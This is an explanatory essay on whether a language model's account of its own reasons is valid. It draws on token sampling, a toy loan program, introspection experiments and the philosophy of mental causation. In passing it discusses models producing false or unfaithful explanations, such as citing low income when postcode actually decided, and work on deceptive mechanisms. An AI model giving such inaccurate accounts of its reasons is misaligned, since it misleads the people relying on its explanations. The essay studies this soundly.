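# Whether a language model's text is a valid account of its behaviour and its reasons

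## How a model's weights, internal states and text are related

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. People often ask an assistant why it gave an answer or took an action, and the model's reply is a self-explanation. It usually reads well, but it may be wrong in a way the reader cannot see, because the model might have written the same sentences whatever had led to its answer. Some critics go further and argue that such text could never report reasons, because arithmetic on fixed numbers determines every word. Assessing either concern requires some knowledge of how that arithmetic works.

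### From text to the next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) lists words, parts of words and single characters, including punctuation, as tokens. Weights are numbers that training adjusts, first on a vast body of text and then, for an assistant, on examples and ratings of good replies. They stay fixed while people use the model. Internal states, also called activations, are the numbers the model computes when it applies its weights to a particular input, and they are different for every input.

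Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion of them in 93 layers. It turns each token into a list of 7,168 numbers, which the layers revise one after another. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights to process any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, known as experts, and the internal state at that point determines which 16 of them the model uses. Which weights the model uses therefore depends on the input.

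After the last layer the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, about 160,000 of them in Kimi K3. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "approved" with a score of 2 and "refused" with a score of 1. The probability of "approved" is 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches 0. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. Teaching slides from Stanford also divide generation into computing the probabilities from the preceding text and sampling from them.

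The random draw limits what an explanation can truthfully claim. Suppose that at T = 1 the draw selects "refused". The internal state made approval more likely, and nothing in it distinguishes this run from the runs that ended in approval. A self-explanation could truthfully say why refusal had a 27% chance rather than a 2% chance, but not that a feature of the application made this run end in refusal rather than approval. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies the point to lying, arguing that if the truth scores higher but the draw produces a falsehood, the falsehood is no evidence that the model preferred it.

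At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token, without a random draw. Hosted models still return different text for the same prompt, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. On a busy server the order varies with the number of requests the model is processing together, so other customers' traffic can change a word in a reply. Outside testers often cannot use temperature 0. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's recent models reject any request that changes the temperature. Testers therefore have to run the same prompt many times and compare frequencies. A model's behaviour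 is best understood as the probabilities of its outputs across possible inputs, with any single output being one sample.

### How the model gets from one token to a whole text

One pass through the layers yields one token. To write a paragraph, the program adds the new token to the input and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

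Here S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the whole sequence after k steps, M is the model together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "followed by". If S(0) is "Should this applicant get the loan?", M might return "Yes". S(1) is then the question followed by "Yes", and M runs on that. M is the same function at every step. Only the tokens carry over from step to step, and the model rebuilds its internal states from them each time. (In practice servers store those states to save work, but the stored copy contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.)

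M generates a self-explanation through the same loop as the answer. When the user asks "Why?", the question follows the answer in the sequence, and M continues from this longer input. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, and no second program inspects M.

When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has given, the internal states at the earlier positions, including those that produced the answer, are the same as before, and the computation at the new positions can use them. The explanation can therefore depend on whatever produced the answer, but the model's design does not ensure that it will. The new question has also changed the state from which the model writes.

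In Shkolnikov's game, a user tells the model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model writes "7". Suppose the game is run many times, at temperature 0 until the last question and with random sampling only for the final reply. Apart from rounding differences, the internal states are identical in all the runs up to that reply, yet the reply may be 7 in one run and 3 in another. So no run can have contained a secret 7 that the others lacked. The model may have leaned towards 7 from the start, but "I had chosen 7" would not describe anything that happened.

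In an example from Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3, a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its hidden reasoning (473, 921, 235, 215 and 222) and shows the user the first three. The user then asks for the other two it has in mind. The right reply is 215 and 222, and the model can give it because both numbers are in the earlier text that it processes again.

This works only if the reasoning is still part of the input, and services differ on that. According to OpenAI's documentation, models older than GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it. Anthropic keeps it for its recent models and strips it for older ones. Switching models mid-conversation can also remove it, as happens when switching from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5. If a user asks "Why did you say that?" after the reasoning has been removed,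 the model can read the earlier question and answer but not the reasoning that led from one to the other.

### Three kinds of text about a model's reasons

The text a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. By the time the answer begins, that text is part of S(k), so it can change the answer. But the text that users see under this name may have a different origin. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning to users; it returns at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI does not return its models' reasoning tokens either. In 2022, Shanahan urged readers to distinguish the bare model from the system around it, which was then mostly a hidden prompt and some turn-taking software. The distinction matters more now, because a reader who judges Claude's reasoning by the summary is judging text produced by different weights.

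An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares several types of explanation, uses some written before the answer and some written after it. Its published prompt for the second kind requires the model to give its answer first and then write one to three sentences on why the answer follows from the supplied passage. This is a request for a justification, meaning considerations that support the answer whether or not they helped produce it. A model can comply fully without disclosing anything about what caused its answer. Many everyday "why" questions are also ambiguous between a request for a justification and a request for a cause.

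A general statement such as "I never flatter users" describes behaviour over a large range of conversations, most of which have not taken place, rather than any particular answer. The position paper *Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes explaining why two nearly identical inputs led to different outputs from stating a property that many cases share. Two runs may be enough to check the first kind of explanation. Checking a claim about flattery requires a large sample of conversations, although one flattering reply is enough to refute the "never".

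### A loan program with three explainers

Nobody can check a self-explanation against 2.8 trillion weights by hand. With two weights it is easy. Take a program that decides on loans from two inputs, income and postcode, each of which is either 1 (favourable) or 0. It computes

score = income + 2 × postcode

and approves the loan if the score is 2 or more. An applicant with both inputs at 1 scores 3 and gets the loan. Remove income, by setting it to 0, and the score is 2, so the approval stands. Remove postcode instead and the score falls to 1, which reverses the decision. Changing one part of the input and running the program again in this way is a counterfactual test, and for this applicant it singles out postcode.

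The program is small enough to test on every possible applicant. Those with a postcode of 1 get the loan and those with a postcode of 0 do not, whatever their income. Income has a weight of 1 and changes the score, but it never changes the decision. "The program takes income into account" is therefore true of the score but false of the decisions, so anyone judging that sentence has to specify which they mean.

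Three small programs each print an explanation of the loan program's decision. Explainer A always prints "income". Explainer B removes each input in turn, reruns the loan program and prints the input whose removal reverses the decision. Explainer C always prints "postcode". For the applicant with both inputs at 1, B and C both correctly print "postcode", so a reader who saw only their output could not tell them apart. A prints the wrong cause, although a good income is a respectable justification for a loan and the one a bank would prefer to see.

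Swapping the two weights makes the score 2 × income + postcode. For the same applicant, removing income now reverses the decision and removing postcode does not.

| Explainer | Original weights (postcode decides) | Swapped weights (income decides) |
|---|---|---|
| A, always "income" | "income": wrong | "income": right |
| B, tests each input | "postcode": right | "income": right |
| C, always "postcode" | "postcode": right | "postcode": wrong |

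Only B is right both times. A statement is accurate if it matches how the system is or behaves. It is grounded if the state or process it describes causes it, so that changing that state or process would change the statement. C's statement was accurate before the swap and A's was accurate after it, but neither was ever grounded, because no change to the loan program could alter what A and C print. A grounded statement can still be inaccurate. A faulty copy of B that ran the test but printed the wrong one of the two inputs would change its output after every swap of the weights and be wrong each time.

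In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it is accurate and grounded, among other criteria. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", which is accurate but may not be grounded. The model may have learned the phrase in training and produce it without inspecting its own architecture, much as C prints "postcode". Testing for grounding in a real model requires something like the swap. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and checks whether the model's statement about those states changes too.

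In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) in effect built a full-size version of the loan program, extending a set-up that Plunkett introduced in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to choose products for 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. Each character had five randomly generated preference weights for attributes such as noise and price. The training data contained the right choices but not the preference weights behind them. In separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier choices, the researchers asked it to state the preference weights as numbers. They also used its choices to estimate the preference weights it was actually using.

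Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although no one had trained the model to describe itself. Because the preferences were random, the model could not have reached that agreement by guessing sensibly what people want in a washing machine. Atkinson and colleagues call the second correlation faithfulness, but it measures accuracy.

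They had to examine the models' weights to find evidence of grounding. They trained further models on top of the early and late versions, one character at a time, and identified which of the newly trained weights mattered most to each task. The models built on the early version described themselves inaccurately, and their choices relied most on layer 49 while their stated preferences relied most on layer 38. The models built on the late version described themselves accurately, and both their choices and their stated preferences relied most on layer 38.

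## The argument that a model has no reasons beyond its weights

Explainer B correctly names the postcode as the input that decided the loan. A critic can accept this and still object that the postcode explains nothing, because the program only multiplied, added and compared numbers. The objection has five steps when applied to language models.

1. The weights settle what the model outputs.
2. Whatever settles an output leaves nothing else to explain it.
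3. The reasons a model states are not weights.
4. So the stated reasons do not explain the output.
5. So text that gives reasons is not a valid account of the model's behaviour.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine related arguments against the view that language models have minds. In what they call the etiological strategy, a critic offers a rival causal explanation of a model's behaviour and concludes that talk of beliefs or desires is unwarranted. They find that such arguments weaken the case for a mind without refuting it, and often assume their conclusion. The five steps concern explanation, which is a narrower matter than minds, and some of them contain a good deal of truth.

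### What the weights leave out

The loan program uses the weights 1 and 2 for every applicant, so the weights cannot explain why it approved one applicant and refused another. They are a standing cause, one that is in place all along, like the dry timber of a house that burns down. The input is a triggering cause, like the dropped match. People who ask an assistant "why?" mostly want to know the trigger. When someone asks why it refused a request today after helping with a similar one yesterday, the weights are usually the same in both cases and so cannot explain the difference. The weights better explain why two models respond differently to the same prompt.

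*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how a prompt can greatly change a model's output while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt pairs a few English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence, the model translates it. Without those pairs, the same model, with the same weights, might continue in English.

A model's output depends on earlier tokens, random sampling and the surrounding software as well as its weights. Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues trace the mistake to the step that splits text into tokens. A model that receives "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to the letters, which explains the wrong count better than any single weight does.

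The critic can repair the first step by replacing "the weights" with "the computation", meaning the weights together with the input, the random draw and the software. The computation does determine the output. The random draw does not help those who think the model has reasons, because the scores still fix each token's probability, and the critic can say that nothing else is left to explain that probability.

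But this repair puts the input on the critic's list of causes, and self-explanations mostly cite features of the input, such as a postcode or a missed payment. The critic therefore has to add that the input affects the output only as a string of token numbers, whatever the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives an example of meaning that has no causal effect. A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but only its acoustic properties break the glass.

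An experimenter can test this for the soprano by asking her to sing a nonsense syllable at the same pitch and volume. To test a model, the experimenter can keep the meaning and change the wording, for example by describing the missed payment in other words or in French. If the decision stays the same across the wordings but changes when the payment was on time, it depends on something the wordings share other than their tokens. If the decision changes with the wording, the critic is right about that decision.

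### Whether a complete cause leaves room for another

The second step, that whatever settles an output leaves nothing else to explain it, comes from a debate about people. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed its best-known form, the causal exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates it with Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Four claims about her are plausible one by one:

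- Some events have mental causes, as when wanting a peach leads Jennie to eat one.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, here the firing of neurons and the contraction of muscles.
- Mental causes are distinct from physical ones.
- No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in rare cases such as a barn that lightning and a dropped match set alight at the same moment.

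The four claims seem inconsistent. If the neurons are enough to move Jennie's arm, and her wanting the peach is something else, the last claim implies that the wanting does not cause the movement. The five-step argument replaces the neurons with the computation and the wanting with the model's stated reason.

Kim defends the last claim partly by arguing that people act for reasons hundreds of times a day, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every act were like the doubly lit barn. He also thinks of a cause as something that produces its effect, so once the physical cause has produced the whole effect, a second cause could add nothing. Some of his critics answer that modern physics contains no such notion of production. The point about coincidence is weak in this setting, because the two causes are not independent of each other as lightning and a match are. The weights of the loan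 program make it true that the postcode decides, so there is no coincidence to explain.

In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo illustrates real exclusion with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel who points at his town at dawn and gives orders. Lights come on and the courthouse clock booms, but the clock booms because of its cogwheels, and the boy's commands play no part. Yablo compares the relation between a mental state and a brain state to that between being red and being scarlet, and denies that it is like the relation between the boy's commands and the cogwheels.

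Suppose trainers have taught a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red was irrelevant. Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Sophie would still have pecked had the target been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it is enough for the effect and includes nothing the effect did not need.

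The loan program allows an exact version. Let *a* be the weight on income and *b* the weight on postcode, neither of them negative, with approval still at a score of 2 or more. An applicant with only a good postcode scores *b*, and one with only a good income scores *a*. So the postcode decides every case exactly when

*b* ≥ 2 and *a* < 2

The actual weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, meet this condition, as do the pairs (0.5, 3) and (0, 7). If the program had used any of these pairs, the applicant with a good postcode would still have got the loan. The explanation "The postcode decides, and hers is good" therefore screens off the exact weights, much as red screens off scarlet.

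If proportionality is the only standard, it rules out useful explanations. "The score reached 2" screens off the postcode, because a program that reached 2 by some other route would also have approved the loan, but telling the applicant that the score reached 2 is of no use. In *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher of science James Woodward discusses a related objection from Shapiro and Sober and agrees with them that if a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22, "X = 3 caused Y = 6" can still be true. He concludes that proportionality is a matter of degree and that a causal claim can go wrong in two ways. It can assert a dependence that does not exist, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured", or leave out one that does, as in "because it was scarlet". By that standard, explainer A's "income" is false, while "because the weights were 1 and 2" is true but leaves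 out almost everything the applicant asked about.

Woodward's own theory of causation gives a second reply. On that theory, X causes Y if changing X from outside, with other possible causes held fixed, would change Y. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can change a mental state while holding the brain state beneath it fixed, so on this theory a mental state can never be a cause. Likewise, nobody can change the loan program from "postcode decides" to "income decides" without changing at least one of its two weights. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what should be held fixed. According to Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, changing a higher-level variable also changes whatever realises it to match, and the realiser is not a rival cause to be controlled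 for. Swapping the loan program's two weights is a change of this kind.

I would not expect Baumgartner's demand to survive outside philosophy of mind.

Heating a gas makes it expand, even though nobody can heat a gas without changing the speeds of its molecules. It is true that no experiment could show the higher-level fact having an effect beyond that of the weights. But "the postcode decided it" implies that a different postcode would have led to a different decision, not that there is any such extra effect.

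Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reserve causal efficacy for physical properties and give higher-level properties a weaker causal relevance. They call an explanation that cites a higher-level property a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that the right physical events happen in the machine without itself causing them. Critics object that this still leaves the mind with no causal effect. The objection matters less for a model's text, because someone who wants to know why a loan was refused needs to know what the decision depended on. A self-explanation can state that truthfully even if Kim is right about which properties are causally efficacious.

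All these replies work best when the effect is described in general terms. A person can hail a cab with many different arm movements, so some philosophers hold that a belief explains why someone hailed a cab, while the details of the brain state explain exactly how the arm moved. Similarly, the danger of a request may explain why a model refused it. But the choice between opening the refusal with "unfortunately" or "sadly" may have depended on a rounding difference or random sampling, in which case no reason explains it. A model therefore has much less basis for giving a reason for a single word than for a refusal.

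### The same argument applied to people and to weights

The parity objection is that if a complete physical cause rules out every other explanation, then neurons rule out human reasons too. Nobody would ever eat a peach because they wanted it, and no witness would ever have truthfully told a court why they did something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that exclusion also threatens any other property that different physical arrangements can realise, including those of biology, meteorology and geology.

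Weights can also be physically realised in more than one way, because a weight is a number and different makes of chip can store the same number differently. The voltages in a chip determine its output as fully as the weights do. If the weights leave nothing for reasons to explain because they determine the output, then the voltages leave nothing for the weights to explain. A critic who dismisses reasons but keeps weights needs another argument for stopping at that level.

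One way to defend the five steps is to accept their conclusion in every field and hold that only fundamental physics explains anything. That position is consistent, but it is no longer an objection to language models in particular, because it also makes a doctor's account of a heart attack invalid.

Another response is to identify each human reason with a brain state, so that there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. Many philosophers take this view of the mind. But it helps the critic little, because a model's reason might equally be identical to a pattern in its internal states. That would cast doubt on the third step, that stated reasons are something other than the numbers.

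The better answer is that there are independent grounds for believing that people have reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including moral responsibility, which seems to require that decisions move bodies. It also cites Donald Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it. For example, a student may want to impress the teacher and yet ask a question only because he wants to know the answer. A defender of the argument can say that nobody has established anything comparable for models. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the argument's second step, because the defender now claims that models lack whatever makes a state a reason and no longer relies on the fact that numbers determine their output. Parity doesn't show that models have reasons either, since physics also determines the course of a river, and nobody thinks rivers have reasons.

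Nobody can write down the complete state of Jennie's brain, so the best explanation available is that she wanted the peach. But anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, and if those weights were a usable explanation, people would need reasons less to explain models than to explain one another.

### Descriptions at different levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that an information-processing system needs to be described at three levels. The computational level specifies the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry them out. At the computational level, the loan program approves applicants with a good postcode. At the algorithmic level, it forms a weighted sum and compares it with 2. At the implementation level, it is a pattern of voltages in a chip. All three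 descriptions are true at once.

According to Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, phrases such as "it only predicts the next token" accurately describe the training objective but explain almost nothing about the procedures that training produced. Kelly compares them to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river carved this particular valley. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds that, in a language model, the boundaries between this scheme's levels are usually a choice that needs an argument. For example, the weights could count as part of the algorithm or as part of its implementation.

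Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of denying that a system has a cognitive capacity just because its operations can be described in low-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. To rule out a capacity, a critic also needs evidence that a system of that description cannot implement it. Without that evidence, the low-level description does not settle whether the system has it.

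The third step of the argument, that stated reasons are not weights, seems plausible because it is ambiguous. It could mean that a stated reason is not any single weight, which is true of "postcode decides", or that it is separate from the weights altogether, which the critic needs in order to conclude that stated reasons explain nothing. But "postcode decides" describes how the two weights compare with the threshold, so it is not separate from them. If someone raises the income weight from 1 to 2 and leaves the postcode weight at 2, an applicant with a good income and a bad postcode now scores 2 and gets the loan. "Postcode decides" is then false, although the postcode weight has not changed.

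Whether a statement about a system's procedure is true also depends on the system's internals. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, contrasts a table of stored products with a rule for multiplying. For single-digit numbers, the table needs only 100 entries, and both systems give the same answers. The statement "It worked the answer out by repeated addition" could be true of the rule but would be false of the table. Nobody could tell from the single-digit answers alone which system had produced them.

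### Whether a full list of weights explains anything

Someone with all of a trained network's weights can calculate any of its internal states. But Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those numbers. People understand the code that defines and trains the network well, and it may be fewer than 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well.

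Reading out the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 at one per second would take about 89,000 years, and the listener would still have to run the model to find out whether a different postcode would have changed its decision. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence, typically causal ones. The weights contain all of these relations, but no listener could extract them from a recital. The weights are still extremely useful because they allow anyone to run every counterfactual test, and the results of those tests, put into words, explain the decision.

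The short statement "Postcode decides" is exactly true of the loan program. A critic might reply that brevity is only a human convenience and that the list remains the complete truth. Some philosophers do regard proportionality as a rule of good conversation and not as part of causation, but a statement can be both convenient and true.

For larger networks it was unclear in 2019 whether anything comparable existed between the weights and plain words. Researchers have since found some examples. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss "grokking", in which a model appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples and then abruptly begins to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same point, as if one rule had replaced many stored answers. Kelly cites a mechanism that researchers isolated in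 GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It picks out the indirect object of a sentence, the person to whom someone gives something, and it consists of 26 attention heads in 7 groups. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens.)

Even in a simple artificial network, many parts can hide a simple pattern. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) describes a network of 5,000 units whose activity varies in only six independent ways. Results of this kind are still scattered. Beckmann and Queloz call the field "pre-paradigmatic", with little agreement on an overall framework. Kelly warns that a complete catalogue of such mechanisms would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine.

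The need for compactness also creates a problem for a model's explanations of itself. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any short description can capture a system that has absorbed the complexity of the world. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. If a model's decision on a loan application draws on thousands of small regularities, a one-sentence reason must leave most of them out. In Woodward's terms this is an omission, and the sentence can still be true as long as it doesn't add that nothing else mattered.

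### Whether text about reasons can be true

The fifth step, that text giving reasons is not a valid account of behaviour, would not follow even if the other four were true. Some text about a model describes what it does without explaining it. For example, "The program approves everyone with a good postcode" is true because it holds for every possible applicant, and checking it doesn't require a theory of causation.

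For text that does explain, the phrase "stated reasons" in the fourth step conflates a statement with what it is about. The postcode influenced the decision, although the word "postcode", printed afterwards, did not. Similarly, a historian's sentence about the causes of a war can still be correct even though the sentence did not help to start the war.

If any reason a model has consists entirely of facts about its weights, then the weights determine which statements about its reasons are true. In the loan program, swapping the two weights was enough to make "postcode decides" false. Such statements can be right or wrong because the reasons depend on the weights, so that dependence does not make talk of reasons invalid.

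The weights also produce the explanation, but this does not mean, as the critic may claim, that the model would have written it whether or not it was true. Explainer B is as mechanical as explainer C, yet what B prints depends on which input decides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that prints random syllogisms. After a million invalid ones, it happens to print that humans are animals, animals are mortal, and therefore humans are mortal. The conclusion is true and the premises support it, but that support is not why the machine printed it. The machine's flaw is that it relies on luck, since a different mechanism could check whether the premises support the conclusion before printing it.

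The critic is right that when a model's account of its reasons conflicts with a sound test of its computation, the account is wrong. Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's low income was the reason. Testers rerun it a hundred times with a high income, and it refuses just as often. They rerun it with the original income and another postcode, and it nearly always approves. The explanation is wrong about what the decision depended on, however fluent or insistent the model is. Asking it again only produces more text by the same process. People usually accept one another's word about their reasons unless they have grounds for doubt. A language model's word does not warrant the same trust by default, because nothing in the model's design ensures that its explanation draws on whatever produced the answer.

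## Whether a model has reasons that its text could report

A critic who gives up the causal exclusion argument can still hold that a model lacks whatever makes a state a reason. On this view, an explanation that begins "I refused because" would not report a reason, even if it correctly named what the refusal depended on. Whether the critic is right depends partly on what counts as a reason.

### Kinds of reasons

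A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A missed payment is a normative reason to refuse a loan, even if the clerk has not noticed it. A motivating reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, is roughly what the agent takes to favour her action and what guides her in acting. A merely explanatory reason helps explain an action but did not guide the agent. If a clerk refuses more applications late in the day because she is tired, her tiredness explains some of the refusals, but she did not treat it as a reason to refuse anyone.

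A person can have a normative or a motivating reason without having the other, as Derek Parfit illustrates with a jump into a canal. A false belief can give the jumper a motivating reason when there is no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate a jumper who has not noticed it.

The dispute is about whether models have motivating reasons, the reasons for which something acts. Models can state normative reasons, such as the points against a loan. Explanatory reasons are also easy to find, since a counterfactual test can identify them even in the loan program with two weights. But nobody thinks that program acted for the reason that a postcode was bad.

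### Davidson's causes and Anscombe's question

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson analysed a reason for acting as a desire, or some similar attitude, together with a belief that the action would serve it. Suppose a bank clerk sees a missed payment in the file of an applicant she dislikes. She wants to be rid of him and to protect the bank, and she believes a refusal would do both. When she refuses, she has two reasons but may have acted for only one of them. On Davidson's account, she acted for the reason that caused the refusal. Shkolnikov applies this to language models and asks for causal evidence that an objective organises the model's behaviour, not just that it would make the behaviour look sensible.

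Davidson later saw that causing an action is not enough to make a desire and belief the reason for it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would make sense of it, yet he did not let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how a desire and belief must cause an action to be the reason for it.

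Something similar could happen in a model. The words "missed payment" might make refusal more likely because they tend to occur in gloomy texts, not because of what they imply about the applicant's credit. A tester can check this by adding that the missed payment was the bank's error. If the model still refuses as often, the wording probably caused the refusals, and the payment record did not count as a consideration.

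Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different account in *Intention* (1957), on which an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason for acting, applies to it. Someone can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that", but it still applies if they answer "No particular reason". Often the answer describes a larger action that the first is part of. For example, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is working a pump, and he is working the pump to fill a house's water tank. These answers do not name an event inside him that made his arm move, and Anscombe thought it a mistake to treat reasons as causes of that sort. She also held that he knows what he is doing without observing himself.

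The first part of this account suits coding agents, which work through a task by reading files, writing code and running tests. An agent may answer that it opened a file to find a failing test, and that it is looking for the test in order to repair a login page. An observer can compare those answers with what the agent does next. For example, an agent that was looking for the failing test should stop searching once it has found it. A single loan refusal comes with much less activity to compare against the model's answers, so the same method provides less evidence about its reasons.

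Anscombe's demand for knowledge without observation is harder for a model to meet, because a model that answers "Why?" may be working only from its earlier text, as any reader could. Davidson's clerk also has two reasons, and Anscombe's account gives no obvious way to tell which one the clerk acted for. Anscombe's defenders can appeal to the clerk's sincere answer, but this doesn't help with a model, because we don't yet know whether to believe the model's answer.

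### Reasons as patterns in behaviour

Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they best explain. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this view interpretationism. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Its internal parts are not directly relevant.

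Such an interpretation adds nothing for the loan program, because "it approves anyone with a good postcode" already predicts everything it does. It is more useful for coding agents. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these agents divide a large task into parts, often write out a plan and follow it, and try something else when the plan fails. It is much easier to predict what such an agent will do by assuming it has a goal and a representation of the code than by examining its weights.

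Goldstein and Levinstein also list three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a mix of tendencies that shift with the prompt instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two matter little for explaining a single action, because employees also pursue goals that others set, and a belief needs to last only as long as the action it explains. The third is more serious because if small changes in the prompt's wording alter which goal best fits a model's behaviour, there may be no fact about which reason it acted for. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on models' dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive.

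Interpretationism can still keep Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for it. A single refusal fits many interpretations, but rerunning the case many times with different details rules some of them out. If the model refuses when there are missed payments and not otherwise, even when income, postcode, wording and language change, then "it refused because of the missed payments" is a better interpretation than its rivals. For an interpretationist, those reruns leave nothing more to find out about the model's reason, but critics of the view want to know what happened inside the model.

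### Reasons as internal representations

Many philosophers hold that a system acts for a reason only if it has an internal state that represents the relevant consideration and helps to produce the action. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the printing works. Someone finding their way uses only the information about the streets, so the map does not represent the ink.

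In the best-known case in a language model, described by Goldstein and Levinstein, Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that reads a model's internal states, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world, including the condition that the internal states affect the output. Yetman argues that representations partly drive models' behaviour but takes no position on whether any of them are beliefs.

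That gap matters because reasons, on Davidson's account, consist of beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can close it. They distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, as a defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court without believing it. Belief is supposed to follow the evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences could detect either. Probes can also fail in simpler ways. For example, one that worked on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing a negation. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must also vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

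A model's explanation can avoid some of this difficulty by claiming less. For example, "I refused because the file shows a missed payment" requires only that the file's contents guided the refusal, whereas "I refused because I believed he would default" also attributes a belief to the model.

A more ambitious proposal treats parts of the network as reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers has called for "propositional interpretability", methods that would describe an AI system's goals and its picture of the world in ordinary sentences. He says no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet. As a first step, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, compute how strongly each neuron (one of the numbers in the model's internal state) counts for or against a proposition. These are epistemic reasons, which support beliefs rather than actions.

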